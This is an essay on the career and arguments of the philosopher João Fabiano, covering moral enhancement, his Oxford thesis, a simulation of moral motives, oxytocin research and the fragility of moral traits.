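# João Fabiano: career and work on the ethics of moral enhancement

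## Philosophy and early activism in São Paulo, 2007–2014

João Fabiano (João Lourenço de Araujo Fabiano) is a Brazilian philosopher who works on moral enhancement, the use of technology such as drugs or brain stimulation to improve people's moral motives or behaviour. He studied at the University of São Paulo and at Oxford, and much of his work concerns what could go wrong even if such technology worked as its advocates hope. On PhilPeople, a directory of academic philosophers, he lists his research interests as virtue theory, moral psychology, moral status and co-operation, and what these imply for the ethics of new technologies. Before he left for Oxford, he co-founded an early Brazilian institute on ethics, rationality and the future of humanity.

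### The debate over moral enhancement

In his doctoral thesis, *Probing the risks of moral enhancement* (2018), Fabiano defines moral enhancement as technological interventions "reasonably expected to improve moral behaviour or motives". The words "reasonably expected" make it possible to tell in advance whether a treatment counts. He uses "moral improvement" for older methods such as moral education. His definition is deliberately loose. *Rage against the authority machines* explains that many writers require a change in motivation, which would exclude a fine that merely makes people comply.

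The academic debate began with two articles in 2008, one of them by the philosopher Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who later supervised Fabiano's doctorate. Their argument starts from the claim that it is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good. John Harris, an early critic, sets out the next steps in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement (making people cleverer) would speed up, puts weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups and even single individuals. Very few people would want to use them, but even one in a million would be eight thousand people in a world of eight billion.

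Persson and Savulescu also make an argument about co-operation. As Fabiano summarises it, evolution equipped humans to work together in small groups, with traits such as generosity, a sense of fairness and a desire to punish cheaters. But people are bad at co-operating with strangers in other countries, which is needed to address global warming and nuclear proliferation. They conclude that humanity has a moral obligation to pursue moral enhancement, since otherwise it risks catastrophe or extinction, which they call "ultimate harm".

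These arguments call for different programmes. To stop a lone attacker, enhancement would have to reach nearly everyone, including the people least likely to volunteer. Co-operation on climate could improve if many ordinary people came to care somewhat more about strangers, even if many others refused treatment. The argument from co-operation is therefore easier to defend, although it still needs some reason to think that the older methods will fail. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) say only that traditional moral education is "probably" insufficient.

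Harris took them to want cognitive enhancement put on hold until moral enhancement was perfect and compulsory for all. Their 2008 position was milder: they saw a reason against supporting cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future, but granted that there were also reasons for it and did not try to decide which were stronger. If research into cognitive enhancement went ahead, they wanted research into moral enhancement to accompany it. Harris also held that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement, so it would be odd to delay cognitive enhancement for the sake of moral enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, later extended his worry, arguing that opposing further cognitive enhancement would also threaten the development of moral enhancement.

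In the second article, *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) asked the narrower question of whether a person may voluntarily use a biomedical treatment to acquire better motives. He was arguing against the view that biomedical enhancement is always morally impermissible, so he needed only one convincing counter-example. Opponents often object that enhancement helps the enhanced at other people's expense, as when someone takes a drug to become more intelligent and then beats others to a job. That objection applies less well to better moral motives, because on any plausible moral theory they tend to benefit other people.

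Philosophers disagree about which motives are good. Some value correct reasoning and others value sympathy, and more sympathy would not improve someone already overwhelmed by it. Douglas avoided this difficulty by looking for emotions to weaken. He called these counter-moral emotions, meaning those that are bad motives on any plausible view or that interfere with good ones. His examples are a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression, though he allows that aggression may be the right response to seeing someone attack a stranger.

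Douglas then imagined a man named Smith, who has some bad motives and can take a pill that will weaken the emotion responsible. Smith chooses freely and for the best possible reasons, and the pill has no side effects. Douglas considered why Smith might refuse. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects that enhancement expresses an unwillingness to accept what one has been given, but Douglas thought that people surely ought not to accept their own bad motives. He found no sense of "unnatural" that both applies to the pill and gives Smith a reason to refuse it. He also thought that a man gains some freedom when he has less racial aversion or rage to contend with.

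The objection most relevant to Fabiano's later work is that improving one person's motives can make other people behave worse. Suppose two fishermen, Jack and Jim, agree to a catch quota. Jim is self-interested and can see Jack's motives. If Jack is sure to overfish, Jim gets a payoff of 5 by keeping to the quota and 1 by overfishing, so he keeps to it. If Jack is sure to keep his word, Jim gets 10 by keeping to the quota and 11 by overfishing, so he overfishes. Douglas replied with a second pair of fishermen whose payoffs produce the opposite result, and concluded that Smith's pill would probably not increase free-riding overall. That conclusion is reasonable if one man takes the pill, but it is much less informative about what would happen if millions of people did, because the result would then depend on which kind of situation is more common.

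The literature on moral bioenhancement had grown by 2014, the year Fabiano moved to Oxford. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 85 articles.

### Student years

Fabiano's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a bachelor's degree in philosophy from São Paulo, from 2007 to 2011, and a master's there from 2012 to 2014, under Osvaldo Pessoa. The publisher's page for *Humble Primary Intensions*, the earliest journal article he lists, independently places him in the university's philosophy department. He also reports chairing the seminars of an analytic philosophy reading group there from 2008 to 2010. Azevedo (2010), in an interview notice in *Edge of Tomorrow Report*, calls him the group's founding member.

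Few people around Fabiano seem to have been interested in analytic philosophy, the tradition that relies on logic and close argument about language. In the acknowledgements of his 2013 article, he thanks Diego Caleiro, with whom he first discussed its ideas "amid a very impoverished analytical environment" at his university.

*Humble Primary Intensions* is about meaning, not enhancement. It discusses two-dimensional semantics, a framework that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, assigns a word its reference relative to two possible worlds instead of one. In the version Fabiano discusses, a word's primary intension is a function from the world the speaker lives in to whatever the word picks out there, and its secondary intension follows that same thing through other possible worlds. He objected that speakers never know exactly which world they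 live in. Suppose Joey knows that the logician Kurt Gödel died of starvation, which is true both in a world where Gödel had a secret lover and in one where he had none. Joey cannot tell these worlds apart, so he has no grounds for fixing the name "Gödel" in one and not the other. Fabiano proposed making the primary intension a family of functions, one for each world the speaker cannot rule out. He thought this might weaken the philosopher David Chalmers's argument against physicalism, which moves from the conceivability of zombies (physical duplicates of people, without consciousness) to their possibility, but he left the details for later and thanked Chalmers for correcting some "excessively bold" conclusions. His objection may apply less widely than he supposed, because Chalmers's own *Two-Dimensional Semantics* begins from the thought that the world could turn out in ways that would give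 terms different referents, so a speaker's uncertainty about which world is actual is already close to the centre of the theory.

Fabiano was also writing for a wider audience. His CV lists three pieces from 2010 in the magazine *Filosofia*. One was on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits, and another was on Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why there is no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. The third, titled "Immortals or the end of our species?", was an interview with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher known for his work on threats to human survival. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, Fabiano thanks Bostrom for guidance when Fabiano was an undergraduate with little idea of how to build an academic career, and credits Bostrom's work with prompting him to study the long-term risks of moral enhancement.

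Azevedo describes Fabiano in 2010 as a journalist and philosopher who specialised in cognitive bias and was looking for ways to correct lapses of rationality that could endanger humanity. The proposed remedies were algorithms that model rationality and drugs that act on the brain. By 2013 he was also leading a workshop on "social neurochemical enhancement", a topic closer to that of his doctorate.

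### Why has evolution not done it already?

Fabiano's master's thesis, *Human enhancement, evolutionary heuristics and existential risks*, used an evolutionary heuristic from Bostrom and Sandberg's *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008). In 2013 he gave a paper in Rio de Janeiro applying the same heuristic to human cognition. He later wrote with Anders Sandberg, who was Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

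The starting point is a suspicion that many people share: the human body is very complicated, nobody understands it well, and attempts to improve on it are likely to backfire. Bostrom and Sandberg thought the suspicion partly right and turned it into a test. If a proposed change would be an improvement, why have humans not already evolved to be that way? Somebody who cannot answer should worry that the trait has a use that nobody has noticed. They proposed three kinds of good answer:

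- **Changed tradeoffs.** Evolution struck a balance that suited hunter-gatherers on the African savannah, and conditions have changed since.
- **Value discordance.** Evolution favours whatever spreads genes, and people want other things as well.
- **Evolutionary restrictions.** Some changes were out of evolution's reach but are within reach of people with the right tools.

None of these answers requires human engineers to be smarter than evolution. Fitting a car with new wheels for icy roads is much easier than designing a car.

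Their example of mental energy shows how the test works. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of body mass but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, or about 60 per cent in newborns. Mental effort lowers blood glucose, and raising blood glucose improves performance on demanding tasks. Humans did not evolve to have more mental energy because food was scarce for much of their history, and a brain that used more energy would have left less for the rest of the body. Where food is plentiful, this is mostly no longer a problem, and the worst consequence of a treatment that raised mental energy might be that people burned more calories. The proposal therefore passes the test because the tradeoffs have changed.

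Drugs that let people sleep less do not pass so easily. Sleep saves energy, but it has other functions that scientists understand poorly, and if those functions explain why people sleep as long as they do, cutting sleep could be harmful. A treatment that passes the test can still have side effects, so passing does not prove it safe. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) revised the question by adding the word "beneficial". In the paper's sense, an enhancement only has to raise some function above its normal range, and a person might have no use for sweat glands that work harder than usual.

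Persson and Savulescu's account of co-operation fits this scheme quite well. Loyalty to a small group served people who lived in small groups, but the growth of states and nuclear arsenals has changed what is needed. This is a reason wider sympathies might help now even though evolution did not produce them. It does not show that anyone could widen those sympathies without disturbing whatever else depends on them, and in this respect moral traits may be more like sleep than blood sugar.

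### IERFH and effective altruism in Brazil

According to his CV, Fabiano co-founded the Institute of Ethics, Rationality and Future of Humanity, known by its Portuguese initials as IERFH, and was its director from 2012 to 2014. The CV also lists him as a researcher in 2012 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. It is the only evidence for this post and includes no project, supervisor or publication, so what he did there is unknown.

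*Brazilians unite and what is IERFH*, an early notice on the online rationality forum LessWrong, lists eleven members of IERFH, including Fabiano and Leo Arruda. The group's stated aim was to do long-term good by producing knowledge and bringing together people who could think better about the ethical questions that will shape humanity's future. Its work had three parts: ethics, rationality, and the future of humanity. The first task for the future of humanity was to avoid catastrophic risks from new technology, and only then to realise human potential through biotechnology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and global co-ordination. Nobody had yet written the text on ethics, so the notice has "Think Bostrom, think Utilitarianism" in its place.

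The institute had no website at that point and needed translators. Its members met on Skype and only rarely in person, in the São Paulo district of Pinheiros. The writer counted at least 17 people between the institute and the forum's Brazilian users, in a country of nearly 200 million. Fabiano's CV also lists two symposia on the ethics of future technology at the University of São Paulo, in 2012 and 2013, but does not connect them with IERFH.

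It is less certain who founded the institute with him. Diego Caleiro wrote in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had directed an institute in Brazil and found it "somewhat a burden". He did not name it, but it was almost certainly IERFH. Fabiano left for Oxford in 2014. Caleiro recounts in *My Coming of Age as an EA* that he too went to Oxford, and by the end of 2015 he had moved on to the San Francisco Bay Area.

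Arruda stayed and became a director. In an undated forum comment, apparently from 2015 or soon after, he wrote that IERFH was not officially registered, mainly for bureaucratic reasons. Fabiano's description of it as an NGO therefore fits its purpose better than its legal status, at least by then. Arruda added that the institute was concentrating on rationality and transhumanism because effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good, was already growing in Brazil on its own. IERFH shared members and interests with the movement and was willing to help with its projects, but was not its national organisation.

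It is unclear when IERFH stopped work or whether anyone formally closed it. Arruda's later forum profile does not list it among his roles, which include co-founding Effective Altruism São Paulo in 2015, co-ordinating the national group EA Brazil and managing Doebem, a charity evaluator. In his comment about IERFH, he said the São Paulo community had about eight core members and fifteen others, who met monthly and were studying how well Brazilian charities worked. Organisers later announced EAGxSãoPaulo for 22 to 24 August 2025, describing it as Brazil's second effective altruism conference and its first international one. Fabiano's documented role in this history is running IERFH for two years.

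## Doctorate and public writing at Oxford, 2014–2018

Fabiano began his doctorate in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in 2014, as a member of St Cross College. The Brazilian government gave him a full scholarship, which he values at $200,000 on his CV. Savulescu supervised him throughout, and Joshua Shepherd and Roger Crisp co-supervised at different times. From 2015 to 2018 Fabiano also taught ethics, applied ethics, early modern philosophy and the philosophy of science as a tutor and teaching assistant.

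The thesis is dated October 2018. The two examiners at his defence were Thomas Douglas, who had written one of the two articles that opened the debate on moral enhancement, and Allen Buchanan, a critic of strong claims for it. Fabiano wrote for the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which Savulescu directed, but his CV lists no job there.

He published one journal article during his doctorate. Diego Caleiro, his friend from São Paulo, said in a forum comment that Fabiano had looked into the acceptance rates of the top five philosophy journals, which Caleiro put at 3 to 5 per cent.

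### The thesis

In the first chapter of his thesis, Fabiano draws on more than 100 articles and sorts the objections to moral enhancement into five classes: it is not feasible, it would not really improve morality, it threatens freedom, the reasons for it are flawed, and it would not have the social and political effects its advocates want. In the second, he argues that moral traits are complex and that attempts to change them are likely to go wrong. The third chapter is about supra-persons, hypothetical beings with a higher moral status than present people, and what people might lose by turning into them or being replaced by them. In the fourth, he argues that humanity still has strong reasons to pursue moral enhancement, because many risks of catastrophe come from failures of co-operation. In the fifth, he proposes virtue theory, an approach to ethics centred on good character traits, as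 a guide to doing it safely.

He thought most of the objections in the first four classes were weak. On feasibility, he pointed out that Persson and Savulescu's argument requires only that moral enhancement might work. Pessimism also has a drawback, because people who are sure a technology will fail have no reason to study what would happen if it succeeded.

The objection from freedom is harder to dismiss. Harris held that goodness requires the freedom to do wrong, so a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would destroy virtue along with vice. Savulescu and Persson replied with a dilemma. If people can be free when their actions have causes, a treatment that causes good actions is no special threat to freedom. If they cannot, either nobody is free already or people have a kind of freedom that no cause, including a drug, can take away. Harris answered that freedom may be compatible with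 causes in general but not with every cause. He seems right, since a hypnotist's command is a cause that undermines freedom. Fabiano also reports two better replies, that some treatments would help people act on their own considered judgement and that preventing a great enough evil can justify some loss of freedom.

Fabiano considered the fifth class the strongest. Timothy Murphy had noted that many people already oppose nuclear weapons, with no effect on disarmament agreements. Robert Sparrow had observed that a suicide bombing can look like the ultimate act of altruism. David Wasserman doubted that a society of morally enhanced people would work, because surgeons and police officers may need a detachment or suspicion that would be a failing in other jobs. All three were asking whether better individuals make a better society, a question Fabiano had already tried to study with a computer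 model.

### Simulating a market in moral motives

In *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement*, Sandberg and Fabiano (2017) imagined drugs that let people choose their social value orientation, the weight they give to other people's gains relative to their own. An individualist cares only about his own gains and an altruist only about other people's. A prosocial person values both, and a competitive one wants to do well while others do badly. In experiments, most people fall somewhere between individualist and prosocial.

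A prisoner's dilemma, which is not the paper's own model, shows why the weight matters. Two players each choose to co-operate or defect. They get 3 each if both co-operate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose a player values an outcome at his own payoff plus *w* times the other player's.

| If the other player | Co-operating is worth | Defecting is worth | Co-operating is better when |
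|---|---|---|---|
| co-operates | 3 + 3*w* | 5 | *w* > 2/3 |
| defects | 5*w* | 1 + *w* | *w* > 1/4 |

Whatever the other player does, co-operating is better if *w* is above 2/3, and defecting is better if it is below 1/4. Between those values, the player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. A drug that raised *w* from 0.6 to 0.7 could therefore change how someone treats a co-operative partner, but raising it from 0.7 to 1 would not change their choices. A player with *w* = 1 who co-operates with a defector values the outcome at 5, although he receives nothing.

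The simulation scores these two things separately. An agent's "vitality" is the total benefit it receives, and its "satisfaction" is how good the outcomes are when judged by its own orientation. The standard run had 100 agents and lasted 5,000 epochs. In each epoch, every agent played ten games against randomly chosen partners. Most games had two options per player and randomly generated payoffs, but Sandberg and Fabiano also tried classic games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. The agents played a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone.

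At the end of an epoch an agent compared itself with others and moved its orientation towards that of a more successful one:

new weights = (1 − *r*) × old weights + *r* × the other agent's weights

Here *r* is the rate of imitation. Each weighting also had a 1 per cent chance of changing at random, to represent people who try something very different. In some runs a "poverty threshold" removed the agents with the lowest vitality, on the grounds that nobody can live on satisfaction alone.

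Without the threshold, a population that started with random orientations settled into either a population of prosocial agents or one of what the paper calls sadomasochists, who want both players to do badly. Both states are stable because everyone in them wants the same kind of outcome, so two players can give each other what they want, which two competitive players cannot do.

Removing the bottom 5 per cent almost always broke up the sadomasochist state and left the prosocial one. With a threshold near 1 per cent, the population became a shifting mixture of prosocial and sadistic agents, even when it began with the orientations of typical humans. The results at 5 per cent were very similar when the simulation filled vacancies with copies of randomly chosen agents. This suggests that they did not come from its normal replacements, typical humans, who are already fairly prosocial.

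Sandberg and Fabiano present the stable prosocial state as their main finding, assuming that very low payoffs remove agents from the population. But they thought the realistic threshold for removal was below 5 per cent, and quite possibly below 1 per cent, because death rates in most developed countries are fairly low even among the poorest. By their estimate, free choice of orientation would probably lead to no single stable state unless the only drugs on sale made people more prosocial or more individualist. The model does not specify how long an epoch lasts, so any comparison with real death rates is loose.

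In the prisoner's dilemma runs, the population switched between general co-operation and general defection, often suddenly after a slow drift in orientations. Average satisfaction sometimes fell when co-operation spread, because agents adapted to a society of defectors were unhappy even though they were receiving more. Sandberg and Fabiano concluded that when people can choose their motives, each person's pursuit of satisfaction can leave everyone less satisfied, just as the pursuit of individual benefit in an ordinary social dilemma can leave everyone with less of it.

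They also considered a single far-sighted agent choosing the orientation that would best serve its present aims. In a society of typical humans, an individualist does better by becoming more prosocial, which makes profitable co-operation more likely. An altruist does better by also counting its own benefit, and a prosocial agent has no reason to change. The individualist's gain depends on the model's assumption that agents know each other's preferences. If nobody could see the change, others would treat the individualist as before, and its best choice would be whatever served its own interests.

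The agents have no memory or reputation and do not belong to rival groups. Sandberg and Fabiano proposed modelling group conflict next, because groups that co-operate well internally tend to co-operate least with outsiders. Group conflict became the centre of Fabiano's later work on risk. In a commentary in the same issue, *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement While Illustrating Some Basic Divergences*, Søren Holm (2017) called the paper "a very important addition to the enhancement literature". An addendum, *Modelling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement* (2019), appeared online that November and in print in 2020. It acknowledged a European Research Council grant that the original had left out, and did not change the results.

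### Effort and psychological continuity

Fabiano wrote ten posts for the Uehiro Centre's blog, one of them with Caleiro. Several defend cognitive enhancement against what he saw as bias. In *How people are wrong about cognitive enhancement and how to fix it*, he recalls giving public talks during his master's research and meeting listeners who compared a drug's risks with a baseline of no risk. Most of them, he said, were already taking caffeine, a cognitive enhancer with known risks. He also wrote about politics. One post argues that strong welfare states do worse than economically liberal ones on the kinds of inequality that should matter most to egalitarians. Another argues that global surveillance is more about the interests of states than individual privacy.

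His public record on AI from these years consists mainly of part of one blog post and a few answers in an interview. His CV also lists a 2015 panel at Oxford on whether autonomous weapons can be moral in war, but gives only its title.

The blog post, *Effort, psychological continuity, human enhancement and superintelligence*, is probably from 2015, since the blog lists it above a post written almost two years after Edward Snowden's disclosures of June 2013. It begins with the complaint that enhancement is cheating. If two people become equally good, one through years of work and the other by taking a pill, many would say that the first created more value. Fabiano agreed with Douglas that difficulty cannot be the reason, because then making any achievement needlessly harder would make it more valuable.

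He thought the intuition might rest on time. The philosopher Kelly Sorensen had discussed the idea that the value of one moment can depend on what came before it, even if the earlier moment caused nothing in the later one. Fabiano gives the example of 365 people who live for one day each. Together, their lives seem less valuable than one person's life of 365 days. They lack psychological continuity, the chain of memories, intentions and desires that links a person at one time to the same person later.

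A racist who comes to care equally about everyone through reflection and experience passes through many stages, each closely connected to the next. If he takes a drug with the same result, he may pass through only a few. Fabiano concluded that nearly instant enhancement is closer to death than gradual self-improvement is, and so is intrinsically worse, even when the resulting person is exactly the same.

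Sudden changes of character happen without drugs, and some are very welcome. Suppose a man with a violent temper has a religious conversion and becomes gentle over a weekend. He still remembers his childhood, loves his children and goes back to the same job. He may have wanted for years to lose his temper less, and that wish connects him to who he was before. His family would hardly feel that somebody had died. A man who takes ten years to become gentle may well have fewer direct links to his earlier self, because he will have forgotten more and changed in other ways too. He passes through more stages while becoming gentle, but after ten years the convert will have passed through ten years of stages too.

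Fabiano's argument therefore proves less than he wanted. Speed matters little when a treatment changes one trait and leaves the rest of the person the same, though it matters much more if the treatment replaces most of someone's memories, aims and attachments at once. Even then, Fabiano does not say in the post how large the loss would be compared with a benefit such as a man no longer hitting his children.

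By 2018 Fabiano had moved some way towards this view. In his thesis he concluded that criticisms of moral enhancement as intrinsically harmful all seem to fail, and he kept the worry about continuity mainly for changes large enough to raise a person's moral status. He also developed the argument about effort, claiming that once an easy route exists, anyone who takes the hard one makes an unnecessary effort and earns no extra credit. Inventing the pill might therefore remove a kind of moral worth even for people who never take it. Fabiano thought that better behaviour could outweigh this loss, and that for some goals, such as large-scale co-operation, the hard route may not be available anyway.

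In the blog post, Fabiano extended his argument to superintelligence (AI more capable than humans) and whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a person's brain on a computer). He accepted that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might cause human extinction, but added that one with the right goals could still do harm by improving things too abruptly. He thought there might be more value in making the same improvements gradually with weaker technologies.

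The argument applies best to an emulation that rapidly rewrites its own mind, because that mind loses its links with the past. It applies less clearly to superintelligence. If an AI cured every disease next year, people's surroundings would change very quickly, but they would keep their memories and intentions. Fabiano's conclusion follows only if such rapid progress would also transform people's characters, or if a civilisation needs a continuity of its own.

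### Global co-operation and the dilemma of Icarus

The post with Caleiro, *What Got Us Here Won't Get Us There*, is also probably from 2015. Fabiano and Caleiro described a history in which co-operation appeared at ever larger scales, from single cells to many-celled organisms and from bands of hunter-gatherers to the European Union. They doubted that evolution, left to itself, would produce enough global co-operation in time to prevent severe risks, or that it would preserve human values in the long run. The first doubt is reasonable, because larger coalitions have often spread by out-competing smaller ones, and a coalition of all humanity would have no rival.

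The Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post outlines a plan to list possible paths to "massive global cooperation" and discuss how each one fails. Caleiro also wrote on the forum that one of his pieces was a simplified version of an academic article he and Fabiano were writing on the future of evolutionary forces. Fabiano's 2020 CV lists no such article, published or in progress.

Fabiano said more about AI in an interview of 13 June 2016 with the Brazilian magazine *IHU On-Line*. He answered by e-mail in English, and the magazine published a Portuguese translation (Machado 2016, *Mudança de condições humanas*). Asked about the myth of Icarus, Fabiano said that humanity has to choose how high to fly. In his view, leaving human abilities as they are is flying too low, because people are bad at large-scale co-operation and at weighing scientific evidence, but raising them a great deal without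 proper care and research is flying too high.

He considered superintelligence the more dangerous technology. A biochemical treatment might change the human condition for the worse, but there are more than a trillion possible artificial minds that would be hostile or harmful to people, and nobody had worked out how to avoid making one. Even an apparently successful design might fill the world with valuable things and leave no conscious being to enjoy them.

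He proposed first enhancing people's cognition and morality, slowly and safely, until they were co-operative and rational enough to build friendly superintelligences. He thought that people who were more optimistic about superintelligence than about biochemical treatments were claiming unreasonable certainty about the future. To those who thought superintelligence impossible or very distant, he replied that saying we cannot fly is no answer to the dilemma of Icarus. However, his plan works only if moral enhancement arrives before superintelligence, and he gave no reason to expect that it would.

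In its introduction, the magazine paraphrased Fabiano as warning that risk must not become a brake on research. His own answers were more specific. He worried that people who refused to engage with these technologies would have to live in a future shaped by the few who did. He hoped that Brazil, then in an economic and political crisis, would take part from the start, because latecomers to the next technological revolution might fall so far behind that they lost any voice in world affairs. This advice is in some tension with his preference for going slowly, because if every country hurries to avoid being left behind, it becomes harder for any of them to wait until people are wise enough to build a superintelligence.

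## Return to São Paulo and the 2020 papers on risk and moral progress

After his doctorate, Fabiano worked for about a year, in 2018 and 2019, as a researcher at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). According to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded BERI, the initiative tries to reduce risks to humanity's survival and collaborates with organisations such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Fabiano's CV lists his job title at BERI but no project or duties.

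He then returned to the University of São Paulo as a postdoctoral fellow under Osvaldo Pessoa, who had supervised his master's thesis. FAPESP, the state research foundation, funded the fellowship. Its grant record, *Moral enhancement, moral status, complexity and virtue theory*, gives the dates as January 2020 to December 2022, although Fabiano's CV lists a 2019 start. He planned four papers on what he called "the tension between the high desirability and extreme risks" of enhancement. One of them would add group membership and reputation to his 2017 simulation.

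Fabiano published two papers in 2020, both reworked from chapters of his thesis. In one he argued that changing moral traits is unusually dangerous, and in the other he defended attempts to change them.

### Deep moral enhancement and fragility

Fabiano had been working on the danger since at least 2014, when he gave a seminar at Oxford called "Fragility of Moral Cognition". The finished argument is in *The fragility of moral traits to technological interventions* (2020), and it applies only to what he calls deep moral enhancement. This is technology that either significantly changes one person's general traits, such as empathy or co-operativeness, or shifts the normal human range of those traits, even if each person changes only a little. It must also act on the traits directly, and its main expected result must be better moral behaviour or motives.

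A drug that only stopped a judge from noticing race during trials would be too narrow to count as deep moral enhancement. A drug that removed the judge's racial bias everywhere would count, and so would one that made people slightly less inclined to favour their own group, if a large share of humanity took it. A drug for short-term memory would not count even if it led to better moral decisions, because the moral benefit would be indirect.

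Fabiano defines fragility by comparison. For a given modification *M*, trait *A* is more fragile than trait *B* if

distance between actual and expected outcome for *A* > distance between actual and expected outcome for *B*

where the expected outcome is the one people could reasonably have predicted. Side effects that everyone knows about do not make a trait fragile. His thesis is that moral traits are more fragile than most physical and cognitive ones. He compares them to a porcelain dish in the hands of a hyperactive toddler: nobody can say exactly how the dish will break, but it can go wrong in more ways than a stuffed animal can.

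The definition measures surprise, which can be good or bad. Nearly every surprise is bad for a dish because an intact dish is already as it should be. But Fabiano considers human morality badly suited to global problems, so he needs further arguments to show that the surprises would be harmful.

### Co-operation within groups and between them

He had made the most important of these arguments in a September 2015 blog post, *Less cooperation, please*. It concerns parochialism, the preference for co-operating with one's own group, sometimes at other people's expense. This preference tends to be strongest in groups whose members co-operate closely, so a drug that made individuals more co-operative could worsen conflict between groups.

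Fabiano cited a review by the psychologist Gary Bornstein, who observed that groups encourage co-operation by stressing a common identity, promoting patriotism and punishing defectors, all of which also feed conflict with other groups. He also relied on a model by the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, which used estimates of group size and food-sharing in the Palaeolithic. In the model, groups of co-operators without parochialism lost out to other groups, as did groups that were only parochial. Groups whose members co-operated and would fight outsiders on one another's behalf had the advantage.

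Fabiano inferred from this that the brain networks behind the two traits are probably so interconnected that a drug could hardly change one alone. This inference is weak because two traits that depend on separate parts of the brain can still evolve together if each is advantageous only in the presence of the other. The evolutionary account is also less settled than he suggested. Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues (2022) write in *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* that it remains unclear how parochial altruism evolved.

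More direct evidence comes from studies of oxytocin, a hormone that some advocates had cited as an early sign that moral enhancement was possible. Fabiano drew on work by the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and colleagues, who found that oxytocin increases generosity and co-operation but also favouritism towards one's own group. In a note to the 2015 post, he mentioned a contrary 2012 paper by Salomon Israel and colleagues, which reported that oxytocin increased both parochial and universal altruism. He left that paper out of the references in 2020.

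Later research makes this omission more important. *Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* (2022), a review of group conflict in social animals, describes an experiment in which Dutch participants took nasal oxytocin or a placebo and rated how much they liked Dutch people and members of rival nationalities such as Germans. Those who took oxytocin liked their compatriots more. The reviewers conclude that the hormone raises concern for the in-group but does not change concern for outsiders.

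That could still be enough for Fabiano's purposes. Suppose a man gives outsiders half the weight he gives his own group, and is considering a plan under which outsiders would lose 10. He will support it if his group gains more than 5. If a drug doubles the weight he gives his own group and changes nothing else, he will support the plan for any gain above 2.5. The drug has not made him dislike anyone, but it has made him more willing to harm outsiders, though only when their interests clash with his group's.

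In other experiments, oxytocin benefited outsiders. *The effects of intranasal oxytocin on black participants' responses to outgroup acceptance* (2022) found that Black participants liked and co-operated with out-group members more if they took oxytocin and had received positive social feedback. The paper suggests that De Dreu found hostility because he studied competition between groups, and that oxytocin makes people more sensitive to whatever social cues are present. The effect may also vary with a person's other hormones. *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism* (Cherki, Winter and colleagues, 2024) reports an interaction with how a person's testosterone responds. These results count against the 2015 suggestion that oxytocin is a clear example of what to avoid. But a drug whose effects depend so much on the situation and the person is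 hard to predict, as the fragility thesis holds.

Fabiano cited experiments on serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, to show that attempts at enhancement would change moral behaviour, whether or not they improved it. In moral dilemmas, people with raised serotonin made more deontological judgements, which follow rules against harming even where breaking them would do more good. They also co-operated more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. People with lowered serotonin co-operated less in that game and took too much from a shared pool of resources. Fabiano called the findings tentative.

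Fabiano had given serotonin more attention in a later blog post, *A Fundamental Problem with Moral Enhancement*, which placed parochialism within a wider class of "paradoxical effects", in which a change to individuals moves a population in an unexpected direction. People often accept a loss to punish cheats who have done them no harm, and this may help to sustain co-operation. Raising serotonin seems to make people more averse to harming others, and so less willing to punish. Altruism also overlaps with agreeableness, a trait that Fabiano linked to obeying unjust orders, and he worried that more of it might make totalitarian rule easier. The 2020 paper omits these arguments. It also states that people with lowered serotonin rejected fewer unfair offers in a game, but in the experiment it cites, by Molly Crockett and colleagues, they rejected more. That result is consistent with the post,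 since rejecting an unfair offer is a way of punishing the person who made it.

Fabiano doubted that a drug aimed at parochialism itself would solve the problem. He argued that people with little parochialism are mostly individualists, who ignore group membership because they care only about their own payoff, and that co-operators without parochialism are rare. A large experiment reported in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (2025) partly supports him. The odds of a prosocial choice were about 4.6 times as high when the other player belonged to the participant's own group. Prosocial participants discriminated between the groups more than selfish ones did, although in some countries selfish participants discriminated more.

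But the gap can widen without outsiders doing worse. If a selfish man starts sharing with most of his compatriots and a few foreigners, he discriminates more than before, yet the foreigners are better off. Comparing different people also can't show what would happen if one person changed. A reader of the 2015 post suggested that a drug might alter whom people count as part of their group. If so, stronger loyalty to the group could benefit former outsiders.

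By Fabiano's own definition, the example also loses some of its force once people know about it. If scientists expect a co-operation drug to increase parochialism, they won't be surprised when it does. But the example still shows that an apparently simple improvement can have a hidden drawback, which gives some reason to suspect that other improvements have drawbacks nobody has noticed yet.

### Steve's pills

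A mistake matters less if people can notice and reverse it. Fabiano argued that deep moral enhancement could remove the wish to reverse a mistake, because such enhancement acts on higher-order desires, which are desires about what to desire.

He imagines a man named Steve who thinks all violence is wrong but sometimes feels an urge to use it against extreme injustice. Steve takes a pill to become less aggressive. He now finds violence even worse, despises his lingering thoughts that it might sometimes be justified, and takes another pill to get rid of them. Eventually he would sacrifice anything for peace, and he decides that life on Earth is not worth the violence it contains. The original Steve would never have taken a pill that made him favour human extinction.

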